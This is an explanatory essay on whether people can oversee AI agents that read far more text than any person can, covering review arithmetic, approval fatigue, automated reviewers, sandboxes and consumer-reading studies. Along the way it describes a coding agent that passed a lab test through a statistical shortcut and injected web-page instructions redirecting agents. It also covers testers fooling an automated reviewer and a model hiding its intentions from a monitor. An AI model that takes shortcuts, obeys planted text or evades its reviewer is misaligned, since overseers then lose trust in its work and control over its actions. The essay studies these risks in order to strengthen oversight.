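# Human oversight of AI agents that read more than any person can

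## How much an agent reads and how much a person can check

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, reading material and using tools as it goes. When someone asks it to fix a bug or plan a trip, it opens files, runs commands, searches the web and works from the results. Human oversight means that a person, the *overseer*, is responsible for watching what the agent does and can step in before a mistake does harm. The overseer is very often the user who typed the request. With an ordinary chatbot, the user writes most of the input and can read all of the output. An agent collects most of its input itself, more than any person reads, and one passage in that input can change what the agent does next.

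### How text gets in, and how much of it the user sees

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that turns input text into output text and keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every call must include everything the model needs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and describes their work in terms of sessions, requests and steps. A session is one continuing conversation with its accumulated record. Within a session, the user makes requests, each a task in plain language. The agent carries out a request in steps, each consisting of one call to the model and any tools that the call sets off. The software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back for the next step, until a step produces a final answer. An average request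 took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

*Ingested text* is everything that enters an agent's working input during a task: pages, files, tool results, messages, and instructions that load before the user types anything. Engineers measure it in tokens, the short chunks of characters a model processes.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a Claude Code session in which the agent fixes two bugs for a developer, and labels every item by how much of it the user sees in the terminal. The token counts are illustrative figures that Anthropic chose, and they total about 22,200.

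| What the developer sees | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 3,665 | The developer's messages, one command the developer ran, the agent's explanations and edits |
| A one-line notice | 10,490 | Files the agent opened, search results, test output, a helper agent's report |
| Nothing | 8,070 | The vendor's instructions, project instructions, saved notes, lists of tools |

So the developer sees about a sixth in full, nearly all of it written by the developer or the agent. The developer sees only the names of the files the agent opened. In the same session, the agent hands some research to a subagent, a second agent with its own working input, which reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420. The main log may not fully account for what the subagent read. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied one engineer's use of Claude Code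 and found that the parent session's records included only the last internal call of each delegated run, which undercounted the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. To see the rest, a person has to open the subagents' own transcripts.

Long sessions add another gap. When a conversation nears the model's limit, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic now sets that limit at a million tokens for several of its models. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in about a tenth of sessions.

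Both coding agents keep a log of each session by default, so the full text usually exists, but users don't normally see it. On the forum Hacker News, a user complained that they could no longer see which files Claude was reading. Seeing them had helped the user to interrupt and supply missing context. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that the explicit file output had moved to a verbose mode, and that a key press would show further detail. Elsewhere bcherny wrote that the interface now hides the model's reasoning "since most people don't look at it", but gave no figures.

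### Text processed and text read

Because the software resends the record at every step, the volume that a model processes is much larger than the volume of different text in it. Suppose each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens. The distinct text is *na*. But step *k* sends *ka* tokens, so the total processed is

*a*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens, the distinct text totals 200,000 tokens. The model processes 5.1 million tokens, or 25.5 times as many, because it processes all the earlier text again at each step. An overseer would need to read the text only once, so the distinct total is the one that matters for oversight, although usage records mostly count processed tokens.

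The gap is even wider in real records, because a few very long sessions dominate them. Zhu and colleagues counted 54.9 billion input tokens, of which about 430 million, or 0.8%, were new. Vartziotis and colleagues counted 0.99 billion tokens over the engineer's ten weeks. Of these, 94.8% were repeats that the provider served from a cache, which stores earlier computation so that resent text costs less. The repeated text per model call grew from an average of 70,000 tokens early in a session to 372,000 near its end. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, put the cached share of input at 99.3% for another single developer.

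Four thousand tokens a step is on the high side. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the record typically grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step. *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of 600 published runs by coding agents, found a median tool result of under 300 tokens, and only about the top 1% were very large logs. Fifty steps is not unusual, since the median session had about 16, the average more than 80, and the longest 1% over a thousand. At 1,800 tokens a step, fifty steps would bring in 90,000 distinct tokens. The 200,000 figure fits a task that involves many long documents.

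Even "new" tokens include some repetition. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software tasks. In the models that used the most tokens, around half of all file actions returned to a file the agent had already handled. Two runs at the same task could differ thirtyfold in total tokens. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their estimates were too low and had a correlation with actual use of 0.39 at best, so an overseer can't rely on the agent for a good estimate of how much there will be to check.

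All of this evidence comes from programming, and from only 43 developers in and around one research group and two individual engineers. Evidence on other work is thinner. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from the usage records of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, that the average input per request grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000. Programming requests routinely passed 20,000 tokens, while other categories stayed low and fairly flat. The authors work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, and their counts mix agents with ordinary chat. An agent that books travel may well read far less than one that repairs software.

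### What that comes to in hours

OpenAI's rough rule for English is three-quarters of a word per token, so 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words. The best figure for reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. At that rate, 150,000 words take 630 minutes, or **10.5 hours**. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need between 8.3 and 14.3 hours. The lighter case of 90,000 tokens takes 4.7 hours at 238 words a minute. (Using the 5.1 million processed tokens by mistake would give 268 hours, so it is worth checking which count a headline number uses.) At the average pace Zhu and colleagues recorded, about 28 seconds a step, the agent finishes its fifty steps in 24 minutes.

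Both conversion rates are rough. The three-quarters rule describes English prose, but much of what a coding agent reads is code and logs. And 238 words a minute is the speed of someone reading to follow a text, not to find errors in it. Brysbaert reports older estimates by the reading researcher Carver of 200 words a minute for people who expect a test afterwards and 450 for skimming. At those speeds, the text would take 12.5 and 5.6 hours. Brysbaert doubts that readers have such distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Still, an overseer could not keep up at any plausible speed. According to a review Brysbaert cites, nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed the text would take two and a half hours.

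Half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues logged finished within 38 seconds and involved two tool calls or fewer, and a conscientious user could probably read everything behind many of those. The reading burden comes mostly from the longer requests. Averaged over all requests, there are roughly 11,000 tokens of new text per request, which would take 35 minutes to read, compared with 4.3 minutes of agent time. Reading all the new text would take an average of about 525 hours for each of the 43 developers, or about thirteen full working weeks in a period of roughly eight months.

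### Three ways unread text can matter

Most of that text is harmless, and people can skip it without loss. The rest can matter in three ways, each of which requires something different from a reviewer.

Text can **instruct the agent**. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to recommend that hotel above the others. An agent that follows it is in effect taking orders from the page's author. The instruction may be in fine print or somewhere a human visitor never sees. The reviewer here has to spot text that doesn't belong.

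It can also **contain a fact or exception that the agent mishandles**. For example, an agent might book the cheapest fare even though its conditions exclude cabin luggage and refunds. Those conditions are legitimate and appear where they should. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to find them and also know that the traveller is bringing a suitcase and might have to cancel.

What an agent reads can also gradually shift its judgement. Suppose someone asks whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and the agent reads forty pages, thirty of them by companies that install heat pumps. Every page may be accurate, but the recommendation still favours the heat pump more than it would have after forty more balanced pages. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change from *p*(*a* | *x*, ∅), the probability that a model chooses action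 *a* in response to query *x* with no prior reading, to *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*), the probability after it has accumulated text *c*. The definition covers ordinary reading and research as well as deliberate persuasion. Research is meant to cause some shift, so the concern is a shift that the evidence doesn't justify. That kind of shift can't be traced to a single faulty passage, so a reviewer would have to weigh the reading as a whole or run the task again with different sources.

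### When review counts as review

A person can click through an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, without checking anything. So the presence of a person proves little, and a usable definition has to look at results. Let *h* be the probability that the reviewer stops a harmful case (the *catch rate*), and *f* the probability that the reviewer stops a harmless one. **Review is meaningful when *h* is clearly higher than *f*.**

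The two rates need to be compared because either one alone is misleading. A reviewer who refuses 10% of actions at random catches about 10% of the harmful ones without judging any of them. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful action but also prevents the agent from doing any work. Even a reviewer who can tell harmful actions from harmless ones may stop mostly harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer stops 60% of harmful actions (*h* = 0.6) and 2% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.02), and one action in a thousand is harmful (the *base rate*). Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer stops six of the ten harmful ones and about 200 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of the interruptions are false alarms.

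To catch a harmful passage by checking, four things have to go right. The system shows the passage to the reviewer, the reviewer looks at it, recognises the problem, and acts on it. If *c* is the probability that all four happen, then

*c* = P(shown) × P(looked at, if shown) × P(recognised, if looked at) × P(acted on, if recognised).

With the complete 150,000-word record and half an hour, an overseer reading 238 words a minute can cover 7,140 words, just under 5% of the text. If the harmful passage could be anywhere, the second factor, the chance that the overseer reaches it, is about 0.05. If we assume, generously, that a reader who reaches the passage recognises the problem 60% of the time and then acts 90% of the time, the product is 1 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027, or fewer than three harmful passages in a hundred. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 0.045, while getting the reader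 to the right passage half the time would raise it to 0.27. The first factor is 1 only if someone opened the full record. For a passage inside a file, Claude Code's default display puts that factor close to zero.

The product *c* is related to the definition of meaningful review. Suppose the reviewer also stops cases for unrelated reasons, at the same rate *f* whether or not they are harmful. The reviewer then stops harmful cases at the rate *h* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, and the difference *h* − *f* equals *c*(1 − *f*). With *c* = 0.027 and *f* = 0.02, the reviewer stops 4.6% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. The difference is real in principle, but an organisation would need hundreds of known harmful cases to detect it. The chain also assumes there is a passage to find, so it fits the hotel and airline fare examples better than the heat pump example.

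A designer also cannot raise one factor and assume that the others will stay the same. Suppose the system shows the overseer a random half of the text. The first factor falls to 0.5, but the overseer can now read twice the share of the displayed text in the same half hour, so the second factor rises from about 0.05 to about 0.10 and the product does not change. Displaying more text does not raise the catch rate unless the overseer also gets more time or some idea of where to look.

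## Four views of what human oversight can still do

An overseer with half an hour can read about a twentieth of a 150,000-word record. People who study and build agents respond to this shortage of time in four ways. Some want to repair human review by giving overseers better displays, more time and real authority. Others think review is a formality when the overseer hasn't read the text, and want the organisations that build and deploy agents to carry the duty instead. Several developers now have a second AI system do the reading, while people set the rules and carry out audits. Some security researchers would rather build agents so that text nobody has read can't do serious damage. Many people hold more than one of these views, but each view rests on its own assumptions about people and machines.

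### Repairing human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a detailed case for repair. It comes down to four premises:

1. Agents will go on making costly mistakes that nobody can list beforehand, because developers build them to choose their own steps. Testing before release can't replace supervision during the work.
2. Catching those mistakes takes attention, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing at that moment.
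3. Today's agents wear these abilities down. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop looking closely, and they practise the underlying work less.
4. Designers and employers can change the conditions that cause the wear.

If all four views are correct, developers should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. The case for repairing human review depends on the fourth view, because someone who had given up on human review could still accept the first three.

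The third premise goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises and the less they know about its current state. The operator is therefore least prepared in the rare moments when a person is needed. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent and confident. Training could then favour plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

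Their remedies try to make overseers think before approving, or to keep tired people from reviewing. With *pre-commitment*, overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. A traveller, for example, would write down "one suitcase, might have to cancel" before seeing the fare the agent picked, and could then check the fare's conditions against that note. The software can also ask what assumption an approval rests on, or hold back a set of related changes until the user can judge them together. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and choose approvers who don't gain from saying yes, though this last rule is hard to apply when the user is also the overseer.

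An organisation can help test the other remedies by planting known errors, called *canaries*, in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. With enough canaries, it can estimate its reviewers' catch rate, at least for the kinds of error it thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

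They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it shows that the new task is harder, not that people can't learn it. They reject the suggestion that better explanations and logs will be enough, arguing that reading explanations takes the same attention that supervising agents wears down, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session.

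#### Four components, and a laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide the overseer's job into four parts. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its result. *Control* means directing how it works, for instance by limiting its tools or data. *Intervention* means pausing, redirecting or undoing the work in time. Passi is an author of both works, so neither independently supports the other.

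Intervention depends on observation, knowledge and control, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Observation covers the first two steps of review, which are getting to see a passage and looking at it. Knowledge covers the third, recognising the problem. Control and intervention cover the fourth, acting on it, which is the only step a pause button improves.

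Much of their argument comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of labelled data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

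Reading every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. Reading those messages takes about half an hour. Passi and Singh want builders to show a few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

The laboratory's lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, had a cue of this kind. The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that one line rose as the other fell. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. This is a strong example for supporters of repair, because an expert can judge a long chain of calculations from one picture.

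Ryo also described an error that such a picture may not show. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the plot still looks plausible, but each label is attached to the wrong frame.

Guiding the agent beforehand has drawbacks too. The team argued over how much of the method to write into the agent's instructions. When the instructions were sparse, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions, but writing very detailed ones meant the scientists did much of the thinking themselves. Ordinary users face the same choice, and they lose much of the benefit of delegating if they spell out every detail.

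The fieldwork shows that trained people with time and a suitable display can find mistakes that checking the output would miss. But evaluating agents was this team's job, so the cases don't show how a hurried user would do with the same plot. Passi and Singh also don't measure how often their reviewers caught errors.

### Moving the duty to builders and deployers

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines loan terms, medical consent forms and online contracts, and long predates the supervision of AI agents. It criticizes a regulatory technique in which lawmakers require one party, such as a lender, to give another party standard information, expecting the second party to make better decisions as a result. The two law professors argue that this technique regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in it.

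Part of their reasoning resembles the chain of probabilities in the previous section. Law-makers have to pick the right facts, the lender or doctor has to set them out clearly, and the recipient has to read them, understand them and use them well. Each step is doubtful, so they rarely all succeed. They also think the technique misjudges people, most of whom don't want to collect and weigh all the relevant information for every important decision and look for advice when a choice is hard.

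Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems with disclosure. *Overload* is too much information within one disclosure, which a shorter, clearer form can reduce. *Accumulation* is too many disclosures, which improving any single form doesn't change. Their short essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of an American regulator that redesigned its mortgage form and got good results in laboratory tests. At a real closing, that form is one of at least 50 the borrower receives. The essay compares attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker grazes and no one manages. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that people couldn't attend to more than a few of the disclosures they meet even if they wanted to.

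The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Even if a user can properly check a well-designed prompt in thirty seconds, an agent that shows 120 of them in a day takes an hour of careful attention, and the user may be running several agents.

Unread disclosures can also do harm. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that these disclosures crowd out better regulation and can weaken the people they are meant to protect. In one case they cite, an American court rejected a customer's claim that an arbitration clause was unfair, because the customer had had unlimited time to review it.

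They accept that disclosure can work in some cases. People get good at decisions they make regularly, and the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, one scholar replies that the pair overreach and ignore many other situations in which disclosure often seems to work.

Borrowers are an imperfect comparison for people who supervise agents. A borrower is usually a novice making a rare decision, while a programmer who supervises an agent every day may know the work well and can stop the agent at any time. But the programmer also sees far more prompts than a borrower sees mortgages, and most of those prompts concern harmless actions.

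Ben-Shahar and Schneider decline to name a replacement for disclosure because they doubt that one remedy could suit so many different problems. Green (2021) does argue that when the people assigned a task can't do it, someone else must. Green surveyed 41 policies that provide for human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies give false reassurance by assuming that people can, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

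The second flaw, Green argues, is that weak review can do harm, because a nominal safeguard affects what everyone else does. A company that adds an approval prompt, for example, can blame the user who clicked it. Passi and Singh share this worry and use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the harm.

Green would replace reliance on the individual overseer with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for a decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Then the public must be able to review that justification and must approve it democratically before the agency may go ahead. Green grants that better design might help overseers somewhat, but he would require the agency to prove that it does.

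Extending this to agents takes some adjustment, since no public body votes on whether a programmer may use a coding agent. The burden of proof carries over most easily. Anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard should have to show that it stops harmful cases. Making builders legally responsible for harm gives them the incentive to find out how to prevent it, but does not settle which methods work, whether better displays, automated checks or tighter limits.

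### Letting machines read while people set the rules

Developers of coding agents have gone furthest in taking the user out of routine approvals. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can change only certain files and can't reach the network. It has to ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why OpenAI now offers a mode in which a separate agent answers most of these requests instead of the user.

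When software keeps interrupting people for approval, some switch the restrictions off. Others write a rule so broad that it permits nearly anything. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI, for example, had allowed every command that began with the word "python". The rest go on approving, sometimes without understanding what they approve. On this view, it is therefore fair to compare an automated reviewer with a tired or absent person rather than a careful one.

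Their next premise is that the main agent and its reviewer should be separate. Developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which pushes it to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should go ahead, given what the user asked for and what the action could damage. Engineers can test and improve that decision separately. Machine reading also gets better and cheaper as models do, while human reading speed stays the same. People still write the policy, handle the cases the reviewer sends back, and audit the results.

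Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that prompts demand dozens or hundreds of security decisions from a developer every day. Both companies sell agents, and agents that interrupt less are easier to sell. But Mitchell and colleagues give a similar diagnosis of prompt fatigue, and they have no product that it would help them sell.

Researchers in an older tradition, usually called *scalable oversight*, study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. They often propose using other AI systems to help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made a well-known proposal to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge can follow a short exchange instead of reading all the underlying material. The method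 rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

In a debate, machines select what the person reads but the person still decides, whereas in automated approval the machine decides and the person may never see the case. Automated code review can work either way. OpenAI trained a reviewer that can search a whole code base and run the code it is checking, and describes it as one layer of defence among several. An engineer can read its comments and make the decision. In the airline fare example, a machine can easily read every condition on forty fares, but if the traveller never mentioned a suitcase, only the traveller can recognise the mistake. An assistant might prevent it by bringing up the luggage rule, but not by silently approving a booking within budget.

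Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands. The team also acknowledges that it checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harm done inside, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless. They call for other kinds of monitoring alongside the reviewer.

### Limiting what unread text can do

All the approaches so far rely on someone or something recognising a problem, or on making someone answer for it afterwards. Security engineers have a reason to distrust recognition, which is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer stops 99% of malicious passages, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

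1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. So a reviewer who is excellent at catching honest mistakes can still be inadequate against an attacker who chooses the text.

The alternative is to limit what the agent can do. Text can't delete a file or send a payment by itself; an agent has to act on it. If the software around the agent blocks the most harmful actions, the agent can't carry them out, even if nobody noticed the passage that called for them. Engineers call such a limit deterministic, meaning that a rule against all payments blocks them every time, however persuasive the text is. Trębacz and colleagues concede that their reviewer gives up this guarantee in exchange for flexibility, and they don't expect systems of its kind ever to provide it.

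A blanket ban would make many agents useless, so designers look for narrower limits. One is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, bases the agent's plan on the user's request alone. Text from pages or files can supply values for the plan but can't add steps to it. If a hotel page contained an instruction to forward the user's emails, the agent wouldn't follow it, because the plan doesn't include forwarding emails.

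The protection covers only some of the harms that unread text can cause. An agent comparing hotels would still have to take the hotel page into account somehow, and the page could contain false praise. An agent with permission to book flights can book a bad fare without breaking any rule. Forty pages that lean towards heat pumps contain no instruction to separate out. Supporters can reply that these harms are mostly smaller or easier to reverse than a stolen password, and that a safety system is meant to prevent the severe ones. That is reasonable for travel but less so for medical or legal research, where a wrong conclusion may be the worst outcome.

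Limits also get in the way of useful work. Sometimes a user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as a list of tasks in a colleague's message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. People who get annoyed enough with the limits switch them off and lose the guarantee they provided.

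### Where the views fit together and where they collide

People who hold these views borrow from each other. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks of anything that doesn't need human judgement. Passi and Singh address all their recommendations to builders and deployers. They want deployers to adopt an agent only if they can get access to logs and independent assessments, and to give overseers the authority to halt it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent replaces the person at the edge of the sandbox but doesn't change the sandbox's limits. Anthropic doesn't offer its automated check as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Green's demand for evidence would allow human review wherever someone could show that it works.

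A sensible organisation could combine these views by blocking the worst actions, having a machine check most of the others, leaving a few decisions to a rested expert, and accepting responsibility for the whole system. Some of the disagreements would still remain.

Mitchell and colleagues, like Passi and Singh, want to add friction, in the form of deliberate points at which the user has to stop and think. Trębacz and colleagues have watched users get round such points, and consider the friction itself a security risk. Both could be right if rare, important prompts make people think, while frequent, trivial ones make them look for a way to turn them off. That would be a reason to have machines or fixed limits handle the trivial cases.

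However, people who audit a machine's decisions once a month get little practice at the work they are auditing, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they regularly do the task unaided, which uses some of the time that automation saved.

People also disagree about how weak review affects the rest of the system. Those who want to repair weak review would keep it in place while improving it, but Green argues that having a poor safeguard is part of the reason nobody builds a better one.

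### The questions that divide them

Much of this depends on facts, the first being whether people read what a system shows them. Supporters of repair don't need people to read everything, but they do need them to read a small, well-chosen part. If users skip even short and important text, better displays will fail however expert those users are.

Reading may not be enough to catch errors. Ryo's shifted labels suggest that a careful expert can look directly at a faulty result and see nothing wrong. If that is common, extra time and attention will help less than their supporters hope, and the case for fixed limits gets stronger.

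Summaries, flags and source marks are meant to help people oversee an agent effectively with little reading. Their value depends on whether they raise the share of harmful actions that people catch without making people stop many more harmless ones. An aid can also backfire if people take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong.

A high average score is not enough reason to trust an automated reviewer. The reviewer may miss the same things as the agent it checks, especially if the two use similar models, and an attacker can write text designed to get past it. People also need a way to find out when the reviewer has failed, which recreates, on a smaller scale, the problem of having too much to read.

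The last question is who is responsible when a harmful passage gets through, and evidence alone can't answer it. Catch rates can show that a user had almost no chance of stopping a mistake, and design records can show that a builder could have prevented it with little effort. But whether the user should still be held responsible for a task they chose to delegate also depends on fairness and incentives, because whoever is held responsible will decide how much freedom agents get.

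## Whether people read the text put in front of them

Better displays can help only if overseers read them. Companies have shown people contracts, privacy policies and permission screens for decades, and researchers have recorded how many people open them and how long they spend on them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns consumers, who differ from overseers in important ways, but it gives a first estimate of how much reading to expect from someone who has other things to do.

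### Licences, terms and permission screens

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) uses the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. The visitors had let a research company record every page they opened, so the figures don't depend on memory. One or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the end-user licence, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the software and what the seller owes if it fails. Most of them read only a small part of it.

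An earlier version of the study, a 2009 working paper with a smaller sample of 66 companies, gives more detail. Bakos and colleagues left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" to the licence, so everyone in the sample was free to ignore it. In 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, the shopper looked at the licence for at least a second. The median look lasted 29 seconds, enough to read about 115 words at the average speed of 238 words a minute, or 5% of the average licence's 2,277 words. Shoppers rarely read about the terms elsewhere either. In 148,552 sessions, only three people opened a page about licence terms on any of 25 popular consumer and technology sites.

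Someone who never opens a licence might still read terms that appear on the screen. To test this, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented (*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 2016). The students could skip the privacy policy with one click, but they all had to pass through the terms of service, which required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The same researchers repeated the experiment with people aged 50 and over, changing the payment to a kidney (*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, 2022).

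| | Students | People aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Missed the planted clauses, by the researchers' count | 98% | 99.2% |

The older group's terms were 4,741 words long, about 20 minutes of reading. The last row may be a little too high, because the researchers asked that group an open question about concerns and counted who brought up the kidney. Some people may have seen the clause, taken it for a joke and said nothing. Participants also thought they were testing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. Still, hardly anyone could have read more than a few paragraphs in 32 seconds.

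The refusals in the older group show why counting how often people say no can be a poor measure of oversight. About one person in six rejected the terms, but only four of the 500 mentioned the kidney, and the people who refused had spent no longer reading than those who accepted. Most of the 83 refusals probably had nothing to do with the clause. Among the students, however, those who refused had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

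Asking people how much they read is not a reliable way to find out. The older participants said they had spent about 12 or 13 minutes on the terms of service when they joined real social networks, roughly nine times as long as they spent on NameDrop's. An overseer's account of how carefully they review could be just as far off.

Long legal documents are the easiest text to skip, so a short text is a better test for approval prompts. In 2012, Android phones showed a list of an app's permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, just before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues asked 308 users what they had looked at before their last installation, and 17% mentioned the permissions. The researchers then watched people install a coupon app on their own phones. Of 24 people, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten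 didn't know that the screen they had just passed contained one.

People who looked at the permissions didn't necessarily understand them. Of 302 people who answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, eight got all three right. Those who said they had looked at permissions scored 30% on average, compared with 19% for the rest. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls, so many had probably read the heading and guessed the rest. These figures describe an older design of Android, before it let users decide on permissions one at a time.

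### Deciding to skip and failing to notice

A person may skip a text because they judge that reading it isn't worth the time, which economists would call *rational*. Skipping it through *inattention* means never weighing the matter at all. Both look like a quick click to an observer, but they respond to different remedies. Someone who skips rationally will read more if the text gets shorter or the stakes rise, while an inattentive person may not notice either change.

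Reading everything takes a lot of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, collected the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year in 2008. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent an average of 72 minutes a day online. Skimming would still take 154 hours, because participants needed about six minutes to find one basic fact in a policy. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies".

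McDonald and Cranor's figures also allow a rough test of when reading pays. Let *q* be the probability that reading a text prevents a loss, *L* the size of that loss to the reader, and *T* the value of the time spent. Reading is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *T*.

McDonald and Cranor value an hour at home at $4.48 and an hour at work at $35.86. Spending ten minutes at home reading a policy costs 75 cents, which is worthwhile if reading it has more than a 0.75% chance of preventing a $100 loss. The 150,000-word record of one long agent task takes 10.5 hours to read, which costs about $377 at work. If reading would prevent a loss in one task out of a thousand, that loss has to exceed $377,000 for reading every record to be worthwhile.

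For most tasks, then, an overseer can reasonably choose not to read the full record. This should worry anyone who relies on that overseer, for two reasons. The loss *L* includes only what the reader stands to lose, so a contractor may sensibly skip text that could ruin a client. And *q* falls as agents improve. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the possible loss must be ten times larger to justify reading. If each mistake still does only as much damage as before, sensible people will read less.

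People's explanations mostly fit the idea that they choose not to read. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) surveyed 182 students about click-through agreements, terms a user accepts by clicking a button. Over 80% said they didn't really read them. Nearly a third of the non-readers said the agreements were too long, and about 30% said they were all the same. Almost a fifth thought they had no choice but to accept. Students who enjoyed hard thinking, or who scored high on a test of everyday attentiveness, were no more likely to read. Plaut and Bartlett take this as evidence against the common view that people skip contracts because of limited mental capacity.

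However, a sensible choice can rest on a false belief. In the same survey, 61% said that these agreements don't allow the seller to collect and share information about the user, though they commonly do. On average, students who used Apple's iTunes answered two of six questions about its terms correctly. If people skip a text because they wrongly think they know what it contains, skipping it won't correct them.

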